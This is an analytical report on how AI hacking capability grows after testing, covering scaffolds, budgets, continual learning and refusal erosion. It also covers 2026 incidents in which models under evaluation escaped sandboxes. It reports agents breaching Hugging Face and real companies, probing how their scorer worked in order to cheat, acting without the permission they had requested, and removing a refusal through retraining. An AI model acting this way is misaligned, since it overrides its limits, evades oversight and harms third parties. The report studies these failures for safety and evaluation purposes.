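This is good evidence of inference gains, because the budget grew while the weights stayed the same. The evidence on scaffolds is weaker, because AISI could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model. To measure a systems gain, testers would need to run the same weights on the same tasks with the same budget and change only the scaffold. To measure the effect of stored notes, they would compare an agent that keeps its notes between attempts with one that starts afresh each time.

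### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also pay for more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at some attack, the attempts are independent, and the attacker can tell when one has worked. The chance of at least one success, which pass@12 measures for 12 attempts, would be 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. The attacker would need an average of 20 attempts per success, so at $10 per attempt, each success would cost an average of $200.

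Such a model could easily look harmless in a test. If testers ran it ten times, they would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes.

One working exploit among 50 candidates is of little use unless the attacker can tell which one works. This is usually easy in hacking, because the attacker can see whether the stolen file has arrived. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI found extra computing power helps most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit.

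The assumption that attempts are independent is much less reliable. A 5% success rate could mean that the model has a small chance against every target. It could also mean that the model always succeeds against one target in 20 and never against the rest, in which case repeating a failed attack is useless. The truth may be between these two cases. If the model had a 10% chance against half the targets and none against the others, its average would still be 5%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds would be only about half.

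Defenders can also cut an attacker's attempts short. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out, the attacker has at most a one in five chance of getting in, however many attempts the budget allows. Detection protects live networks better than it protects software, because someone looking for a flaw in a web browser can install the browser at home and attack it thousands of times without anyone noticing.

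If an attacker's agent records why an attempt failed, its later attempts are no longer independent and may be more likely to succeed than the first. A calculation that assumes independence would then understate the risk.

It is also unclear whether a fixed amount of inference compute achieves more in one long attempt or in several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared the two on tasks outside hacking. Splitting the compute into ten attempts raised the average success rate by 28 points on medical questions but by only 3 to 6 points on long computer tasks. The newest models benefited least, and some did worse. A long network attack looks more like the computer tasks than the medical questions, so many short attempts may be a poor way to carry one out.

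### The 32-step network attack

AISI's undefended corporate network, "The Last Ones", shows how the budget and the weights each affect the outcome of a longer attack. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The test does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm.

In its first evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI ran that model and Claude Opus 4.6 ten times each against the same network, with the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of the attack and never finished it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. Because the test conditions were the same, the difference between the models comes mainly from their weights.

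The newer checkpoint, which finished 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's later tests, had different weights under the same name, so its better result does not count as a gain made without new weights. The improvement could also be luck, since two checkpoints with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. However, the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, which the earlier one could not, and this is evidence that the improvement was real. GPT-5.5, which has different weights again, finished 3 of 10.

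The token budget affected how far individual models got. The first Mythos checkpoint was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. Three of the five models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* were also still improving at that limit. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving early, apparently because it lacked the necessary skill. The newest, the later Mythos checkpoint, levelled off after completing most of the attack.

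A larger budget therefore helped the mid-range models most. It did not raise Sonnet 4.5 to the level of Mythos Preview, at least with the simple scaffold that AISI used.

### Big Sleep and the 2025 espionage campaign

Big Sleep, a system from Google DeepMind, is a well-known case of a scaffold in real use. It gives a language model a code browser for finding its way around a large program and a debugger for inspecting the program while it runs. The model can use these tools to test its guesses about where a flaw might be. According to Goemans and colleagues, Big Sleep was the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day.

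Google built both the model and the system around it, so it was well placed to know what the combination could do. Anthropic did not have that advantage in the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, because a Chinese state-sponsored group had built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The group did not need to train a model or steal Claude's weights, because it could use the model through Anthropic's product and design the rest of the system itself.

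These cases show that people build such systems and that outsiders can do so without the developer's help, but not how much the scaffolds added. Measuring that would require running the same models on the same targets without the scaffolds. A state-sponsored group is also a poor example of an attacker with little money or skill. Goemans and colleagues claim that poorly funded teams can also build effective scaffolds, but they base this on other projects, in which third parties developed systems for finding software flaws.

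### How far the base model sets the limit

Sceptics of non-model gains can reply that a scaffold or a larger budget only brings out what the base model is capable of. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known successes, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. On this view, a weak model stays weak whatever people build around it, so developers and regulators should keep focusing on the model.

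AISI's results on a harder range support the sceptics, because new weights raised the success rate from zero to 100%. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* says the range, "Zero Energy", has stronger security than the 32-step network and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although OpenAI reports that Sol finished the 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts.

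The Astra models devised new techniques and built their own tools during the attack, so they supplied part of what a scaffold used to provide. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

These results call for caution because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no security team, and a setup mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. AISI also believes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could improve the results, so Sol's failures do not prove that the attack is impossible with its current weights. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model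 released in 2026 to solve the range, which suggests that even experienced testers find it hard to predict a model's limits.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar difference on real software. The newer model found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had not identified on the same set of challenges. On most of the medium and hard challenges, both models failed.

Goemans and colleagues reply that the number of people who can do harm may grow even if the most capable systems still depend on the newest models. As widely available models improve, more attackers can reach a dangerous level of capability by adding a scaffold or a larger budget. They also argue that better models gain more from complex scaffolds, so these gains could grow as the weights improve. They want other forms of oversight in addition to model testing.

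The objection and the reply are both convincing, but the objection is about the most that any system can do, while the reply is about how many people can do something dangerous. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A new ability in a closed model may therefore be available to anyone within about half a year, in an open-weight model whose refusals the user can remove.

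Most companies' thresholds concern attackers with limited means, so the price of an attempt directly affects inability arguments. The 2024 safety case template describes a non-expert with up to $1,000. At $85 per attempt, this person could afford 11 attempts at a network like AISI's. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 43%. If the price fell to $46, the person could afford 21 attempts, and the chance would rise to 66% without any change to the model's weights.

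## Models that keep learning while in use

Better scaffolds and cheaper tokens change what people can get from a model, but they leave the weights that testers examined unchanged. Continual learning, in the strict sense, means that using a model changes its weights and that the changes last from one use to the next. The model in use would then no longer be quite the same as the one tested before release.

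### What counts as continual learning

Many products already seem to learn from their users. One could test whether this learning has changed the model's weights by deleting all the text the product has stored and starting a new conversation. If the model still behaves in the way it learned, its weights have changed.

Retrieval fails this check. The software around the model searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so deleting the documents removes what the model gained from them. The same is true of an agent's notes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this easy fix with harmful learning stored in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably.

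A model's behaviour can also shift within one conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), all the models tested became much more likely to answer harmful requests when a user persisted, even as the user's messages became milder. This shift matters for safeguards, but it does not change the model's weights or carry over to the next conversation.

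Scheduled fine-tuning changes the weights only through updates, so testers can examine each new checkpoint before it is released, though they may have little time to do so. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn, Will Our Regulations Be Able to Keep Up?*, reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding assistants, was updating its Tab model several times a day. At that rate, nobody could run weeks of hacking tests on every version.

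Some developers also call this kind of retraining continual learning. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) use the term for training open-weight Qwen models further on legal, tax and news work while trying to preserve their other skills. The final training run for the larger model took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. It produced a fixed model that testers could examine before anyone used it, so it doesn't raise the problem discussed here.

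Developers have good reasons to want the stricter kind, since a coding assistant trained in January has no information about a software library released in March and can repeat a mistake that a user has corrected many times. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what a model learned before. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

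### How Titans and Hope change their own weights

Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, gives a language model a second network that acts as its long-term memory. The main weights stay fixed during use, while the memory network's weights change. In one version of the design, the model handles a long text as follows:

1. It divides the text into segments.
2. Before it processes a segment, it uses that segment to query the memory network, and places what comes back in front of the segment.
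3. It processes the segment and the retrieved material together, much as an ordinary language model would.
4. It updates the memory network, making larger changes for material that the network failed to predict.

To make the update, the model turns each piece of input into a key *k* and a value *v*. These are lists of numbers that work loosely like a question and its answer. The memory network *M* should produce *v* when given *k*, and its error is

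ℓ = ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖²

The gradient of this error, written ∇ℓ, shows how to adjust each weight to reduce it. Titans treats a large gradient as a sign of surprise and adjusts the memory in two steps:

*S*ₜ = *ηS*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*∇ℓ

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

*M*ₜ stands for the memory's weights after step *t*, and *S*ₜ for the accumulated surprise. The number *η* sets how much of the earlier surprise carries over, *θ* sets how strongly the new input counts, and *α* sets how much of the old memory fades. During its original training, the model learns to choose these three numbers for each input, and so learns what to store and what to forget.

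Hope, a later design from the same researchers, lets more of the model change during use. Titans uses fixed rules to produce keys and values and to set how fast the model learns, whereas in Hope the parts that do this can change too. Hope also replaces layers that would normally stay fixed with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Some update after every short stretch of text and others much less often, so new material can enter the fast blocks without immediately overwriting the slow ones.

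A developer could undo what Titans has learned in use by resetting its memory network and leaving the rest of the model alone. Almost all of Hope's weights can change during a session, so the developer would have to restore a saved checkpoint and lose everything learned since.

The researchers tested both designs at small scale. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens, while the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. They also added Hope's multi-speed blocks to an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights. The larger of the Qwen models that Chen and colleagues retrained has 397 billion weights, about 300 times as many as the largest Hope model.

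After fine-tuning, Titans answered over 90% of questions correctly on a test that scatters facts through a million tokens of text. In another experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. An ordinary model lost much of its ability to translate Manchu after learning Kalamang, but a version with three levels of Hope's blocks kept nearly all of it. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, nonetheless said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that Google's results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

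These experiments show that a model can usefully change its own weights while it reads, but they don't demonstrate a product that improves over months of use. To build one, an operator would have to save the changed weights after each session and reload them for the next. If each user had separate weights, the operator would also lose much of the saving that comes from running many users' requests through the same model at once. The first commercial uses may therefore be models that many people share, or expensive ones tailored to a single company.

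### The CodeBot example

The Oxford essay illustrates the danger with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so six months later they differ from those of the model that passed testing.

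Continual learning changes CodeBot's weights by definition, but that doesn't show that CodeBot has become more dangerous. Learning a company's file-naming conventions would change the weights too. The danger depends on what CodeBot learns, and the essay describes what it might learn rather than observed cases.

CodeBot might become better at hacking by working with security researchers. They discuss vulnerabilities as part of their job, so these conversations would become part of its training data even if no one intended to teach it to attack. Further training improved some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking skills, but OpenAI designed that training for the purpose, and it is conjecture that ordinary conversations would have the same effect. Conversations contain a lot of noise, but a researcher who runs an exploit finds out at once whether it worked, which provides the clear signal of success or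 failure that reinforcement learning needs.

Who shares the weights would also matter. If all customers used the same weights, an attacker with an ordinary account could benefit from what security testers had taught CodeBot, whereas the new ability would stay with the testers if they had their own copy. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes a future in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. Evaluators would then have 500 changing models to examine instead of one.

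CodeBot's refusals might also weaken because of how users respond to them. Some users who are refused explain that they are security professionals, and most of them are probably telling the truth. Suppose 95 out of every 100 are, and the other five are attackers. If CodeBot learns from whether users are satisfied, it would be rewarded every time it gave in, by honest users and attackers alike, even though nobody had set out to attack CodeBot itself. Experiments support the broader claim that further training can weaken refusals, but the role of users' objections remains conjecture.

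The essay also suggests that CodeBot might learn to recognise tests, perhaps from their formal wording, and behave more cautiously during them. This is the most speculative part of the argument. Chan's more concrete concern is that a model could adapt to tests that developers repeat, especially if the results feed back into its training. Developers could prevent this by testing a saved copy and discarding whatever the copy learned. That would not help if the model had already learned from its ordinary users to behave differently with them than with testers.

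The essay says that a test of such a model has a half-life but doesn't estimate its length. A model that makes tiny changes to a small memory network could stay close to its tested state for years, but one that learns quickly from thousands of security professionals might not.

### Safeguards that no longer come last

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests near the end of its development, after it has learned most of its skills. They then test the model and stop training it, so no later training can undo these safeguards. With continual learning, the model keeps training after the safeguards are in place, on data that its developer did not choose.

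The developer can normally remove a training exercise that rewards cheating, or add more examples of good behaviour. It has much less control over the work that customers give a model. A model that learns from its success at that work will tend to get better at whatever counts as success there, whether or not the developer would approve. There is some evidence that the order of training matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model lost more of its safe behaviour when it was trained on another task after safety training rather than before.

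Continued learning would weaken safeguards outside the model less. A classifier that reads users' messages doesn't depend on the weights of the model it protects, and Chan includes such classifiers among the methods that might still work. Probes are more vulnerable to changes in the weights, since developers usually have to retrain them for each version of a model.

Removing dangerous material from the training data would also protect less if a model kept learning while in use. This safeguard is meant to keep a model from learning the material at all, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals still gets nothing useful. An attacker can put the missing information into a fixed model's prompt, but the model can take in only a limited amount at a time and keeps none of it. A model that keeps learning could take in and retain the same material piece by piece over months.

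Developers could filter what the model learns from during use, but this is harder than checking a fine-tuning dataset that a customer uploads all at once. An attacker could spread the lessons over many conversations that each look harmless. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming and repair work. A model with access to a command line could also discover a technique by trial and error, with no dangerous document for a filter to catch.

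### Whether further training wears down refusals

Researchers have tested part of this argument by fine-tuning models on harmless tasks and then sending them harmful requests. These experiments only approximate continual learning, because they use fixed batches of data instead of live conversations. They measure whether a model complies with the requests, not whether it has become better at hacking.

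In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open-weight model, on 10,000 examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that looked similar. They then fine-tuned it on a single ordinary task. Afterwards it answered 66.0% of harmful requests when the task was school-level maths, 46.4% when it was Python programming, and 6.2% when it was judging the mood of film reviews. How often a model answers harmful requests can therefore depend heavily on which harmless task it learns from.

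When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, even film reviews no longer offered any protection, and the model answered between 76.7% and 86.9% of harmful requests whichever task made up the rest of the examples.

Alssum and colleagues then tried replay, which mixes a few of the old safety examples into the new training. In the method that worked best overall, they stored each example together with the scores that the safe model had given to every possible next token. During the new training, they penalised the model for moving away from those scores:

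loss = task loss + *λ*‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²

Here *x* is a stored request, *z* is the safe model's scores, *f*(*x*) is the current model's scores, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Adding only 250 stored examples to 5,000 maths problems cut the share of harmful requests answered from 66.0% to 0.5%. With harmful examples mixed in, replay cut the share from 76.7% to 2.3%, but that model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% without replay.

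A model in use would learn many things one after another. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado came closer to this by training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in sequence: programming, summarising German news and answering science questions. In all six possible orders, the share of harmful requests answered ended higher than it started, rising on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

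The order of the training tasks had a large effect on how far the rate rose. Llama's rate was only 10.4% after training on science questions first, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of sequences where those questions came last. Not every task raised the rate, and in one sequence Mistral's fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final task. A developer who tested each kind of training separately could therefore badly misjudge the effect of combining them in sequence.

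Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two ways of replaying 500 safety examples. One trains the model directly on the correct responses, including refusals. The other trains it to match the original model's scores, as Alssum and colleagues had done. The table gives averages over three of the six orders. The harmless requests were chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

| Training on the three tasks | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
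|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Without replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay of correct responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Replay matching the original model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both kinds of replay | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the original model preserves its faults along with its good behaviour, so Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests. Training on correct responses nearly eliminated those answers but made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. For hacking, such refusals of harmless requests would largely affect defenders.

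The models learned the new tasks about as well with replay as without it. This is good for the product's usefulness, but it also means that replay would probably not stop CodeBot from learning to write exploits, although it can preserve the model's refusal to write them.

It might also be hard to tell from a model's internals whether its refusals are intact. The Oxford essay suggests tracking the internal mechanisms that produce them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked one candidate, a pattern of activity called the refusal direction, and measured its similarity to the original on a scale where 1 means no change in direction. In Mistral, training without replay lowered the similarity to 0.737, and training with replay of correct responses lowered it to 0.718. The changes were almost the same size, yet the model trained without replay answered about 70% of harmful requests and the one trained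 with replay answered 1%. This measurement could show a developer that something had changed, but not whether the model had become safer.

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may retain their refusals better. Chan argues that forgetting is already less of a problem in large models because they have more room for new knowledge. But she also mentions that someone undid the later training of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, just by training it on a small collection of web pages.

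### Where things stand in late 2026

No frontier developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from everyday use. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that none had, and the Oxford essay said much the same in January 2026, adding that the technology was still fairly far off by AI standards. Others expected it sooner. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. The systems made public since these statements are research projects, although a developer could be using such a model internally without announcing it.

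*CLaaS* (2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes one of these projects. Users see an ordinary chat interface, while the system stores records of the agent's work and uses them to update the weights. On the task its developers tested, updating the weights this way transferred better to later work and led to less forgetting than putting past experience into the prompt. With this design, a user might have no way of knowing that the weights had changed.

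In November 2026, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* reported on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that had edited some of its own weights. Its best edit raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not build up, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The model was not learning from users, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

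There also appears to be no documented case of a model gaining offensive capability by learning from its users. The known increases came with updates, larger token budgets or better scaffolds. Wilf-Townsend mentions cyberattacks only as something a model might learn this way. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a related laboratory result, though it concerns a refusal rather than an ability. An agent retrained the model it was running on, which removed a refusal that testers had put there.

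### Small, readable updates

Because of these risks, developers may decide not to release a model that can rewrite itself without limit. They could allow only updates that are bounded, meaning the model stays close to the version they tested, and readable, meaning people can see what it has learned. Developers can read notes in plain English, search them for exploits and delete them. A small removable set of extra weights is bounded but hard to read. Notes that accumulate for years are each readable, but together they are not bounded, and nobody has tested the model with all of them.

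A company could also let a model learn freely inside its own laboratory and release fixed copies at intervals, after testing each one. Customers would get most of the benefit of that learning, and testers would again have a checkpoint to examine. The remaining risk would be inside the company, where employees would work with the untested version.

Written notes may prove good enough for most work. *When Memories Get Good* argues that models are getting better at using notes, and that developers already have a reason to train this skill because agents rely on summaries of their own work during long tasks. If notes are good enough, developers would gain little from changing weights, which is costly and unpredictable. Goodhart also points to a commercial reason for caution: customers trust a model partly because they expect it to behave consistently from day to day.

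The evidence on whether notes are enough is mixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, some that changed only its prompts or notes and others that changed its weights. Prompt-based methods learned quickly but often lost the benefit when the task changed. One of them gained almost 40 percentage points on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. Only one of the eight methods, which updated the weights, finished a sequence of three different tasks at or above its starting level on each. On tasks inside web applications, however, a written playbook and ordinary fine-tuning both helped the model build on its experience. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of notes.

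If changing the weights does give a clear advantage, companies that have kept to small, readable updates could have to choose between losing customers and relaxing their rules. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a version that learns without limits, or users could add that ability themselves. The pressure would probably be greatest for long and difficult work, such as research or finding new flaws in large programs, where months of accumulated experience help most. A model that had learned a client's systems thoroughly would be an excellent security product, but it would also be much more capable of attacking those systems.

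## Test environments that failed to contain models in 2026

To measure a model's hacking ability, testers have to let the model use it. They run the model in a sandbox, often with the usual safeguards switched off, and assume that the sandbox will contain it. In 2026, models under test at several organisations reached real systems on the internet. Some broke through a barrier, and others used a connection that nobody had closed.

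### Why sandboxes fail

A sandbox runs the model's commands in a container, which separates programs that share an operating system, or in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and is usually harder to escape. Network controls limit what the model can reach. Many tests also need supporting services, such as a store of software packages for the model to install. All of these are software, so a model skilled at finding flaws may find one that lets it out.

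OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, given a web browser to attack, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Testers therefore need a rough idea of a model's ability before they can choose a safe environment for measuring it. If they judge by the previous model and the new one is much more capable, the environment may be too weak to contain it.

The chance of seeing an escape also depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping in each run, and the runs are independent. Testers would have a 99% chance of seeing no escapes in a trial of 100 runs. The chance of at least one escape would be 86% over 20,000 runs.

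A second barrier helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent barriers that each let through one attempt in 100 would together let through one in 10,000. If both relied on the same service, one flaw in that service could defeat both.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working exploit. Most of the activity in the incident came from an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to work persistently and collaborate with other agents, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The models also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

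OpenAI had designed the environment to prevent uncontrolled internet access and to keep the agents apart. The agents could still install software through an internal package store. Agents found previously unknown flaws in this store and used it to reach the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, out of tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside the package store. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines. OpenAI connected its models to the breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

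OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks online, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the secret flags, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

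METR's investigation was independent but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not run the research model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation's scope. Public knowledge of the failed barriers therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

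OpenAI's account includes several missed chances to stop the agents, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

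OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Testers need large token budgets to get an accurate result, but those budgets also give a model more time to probe the sandbox.

The message board also acted as a shared memory. METR thinks the board helped agents reach milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but is unsure how much the coordination helped overall. On July 19, agents running another internal model regained administrator control of the package store using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

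### Breaches through open connections

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

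Anthropic reports that the models used only basic techniques. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped after concluding that it was real.

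Anthropic initially described these cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' behaviour. It revised that view in a later assessment, where it identified in the models both a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also disclosed a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, which it had missed in its first search.

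Anthropic tested its explanation by rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief that everything was simulated does not fully explain the attack. The open connection made the breach possible, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

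Models from Meta and Google were also involved in breaches during tests run with Irregular, and the explanation given was again misconfiguration. Anthropic's change of mind is a reason to treat that explanation as provisional. A configuration error can explain how a model reached a real system, but it may not explain why the model attacked.

AISI had a different problem in July, because it had deliberately given the models internet access and was relying partly on their own restraint. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) puts the number of actions at 19. Mythos 5 took most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

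### Causes of the failures

The cases differ in how much the models' ability contributed and how much the barriers were already at fault.

| Case | Role of ability | Missing or faulty barrier | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, OpenAI models | Agents found unknown flaws in the package store | Shared login details; warnings that did not stop the tests | Both |
| OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | Agents adapted an exploit for a published flaw | An unrepaired machine; keys left from earlier runs | Both |
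| Anthropic's breaches | Basic techniques in the three cases disclosed in July | Internet access left open by mistake | Misconfigured barrier |
| Meta and Google breaches | Not part of the explanation given | Misconfiguration during tests with Irregular | Misconfigured barrier, provisionally |
| AISI's July incident | No escape necessary | Internet access allowed, without a reliable way to stop out-of-scope actions | Missing barrier |

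None of these is a clear case of a well-run sandbox failing only because the model was too capable. The Hugging Face incident comes closest. After OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, agents found another that was previously unknown, so fixing known weaknesses was not enough. But the breach might not have happened if staff had stopped the tests after the June alert.

The two causes also interact. A configuration error such as an open connection does little harm if the model can't break into anything it finds, but the same error becomes dangerous when a more capable model can, even if nobody has changed the environment.

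These cases are only indirect evidence about models in public use, because the models were being tested without their normal safeguards and none had gained its ability after release. OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it tested. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that those in the autonomous mode of its coding product would have blocked two of them.

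A company that lets a coding agent run commands faces a similar problem after release, because better tools or a larger budget could make the agent too capable for its sandbox to contain.

### Ability and willingness

A model escapes a test environment only if it is able to and acts on that ability. In September, AISI reported on simulations of supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by compromising software or services it depends on. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's hacking classifiers. Nobody had asked the model to attack the out-of-scope targets. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

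The completion rates alone don't show whether Astra was better at attacks than Sol or more willing to attempt them, because each rate is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If both models had attempted attacks in 30% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, and the whole difference would be one of ability. If both models had succeeded whenever they tried, Astra would have attempted attacks almost five times as often as Sol.

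Astra was willing and able to carry out an unauthorised attack in at least 29.2% of runs under those conditions. Sol's rate was 6.3%, but it may also have tried and failed in other runs.

Other tests give some evidence about willingness in particular. Socket, a software security company, notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. Socket argues that such findings undercut OpenAI's portrayal of Astra as much better behaved than Sol. Weaker models misbehave too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal.

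Training can increase this willingness. OpenAI found that probing out-of-bounds infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. Some tasks could not work as intended, and the model earned a reward when it found a workaround. The agents in the July tests had also trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available.

Instructions can also have a large effect. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI replaced the simple instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. The models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1% of its original level. Different instructions are unlikely to remove much hacking skill, so this result is better evidence about willingness than the comparison between Astra and Sol.

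Anthropic's newer models also behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. It was in fact simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a model with no observed failures may not be reliable in other settings.

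### Changes to test environments

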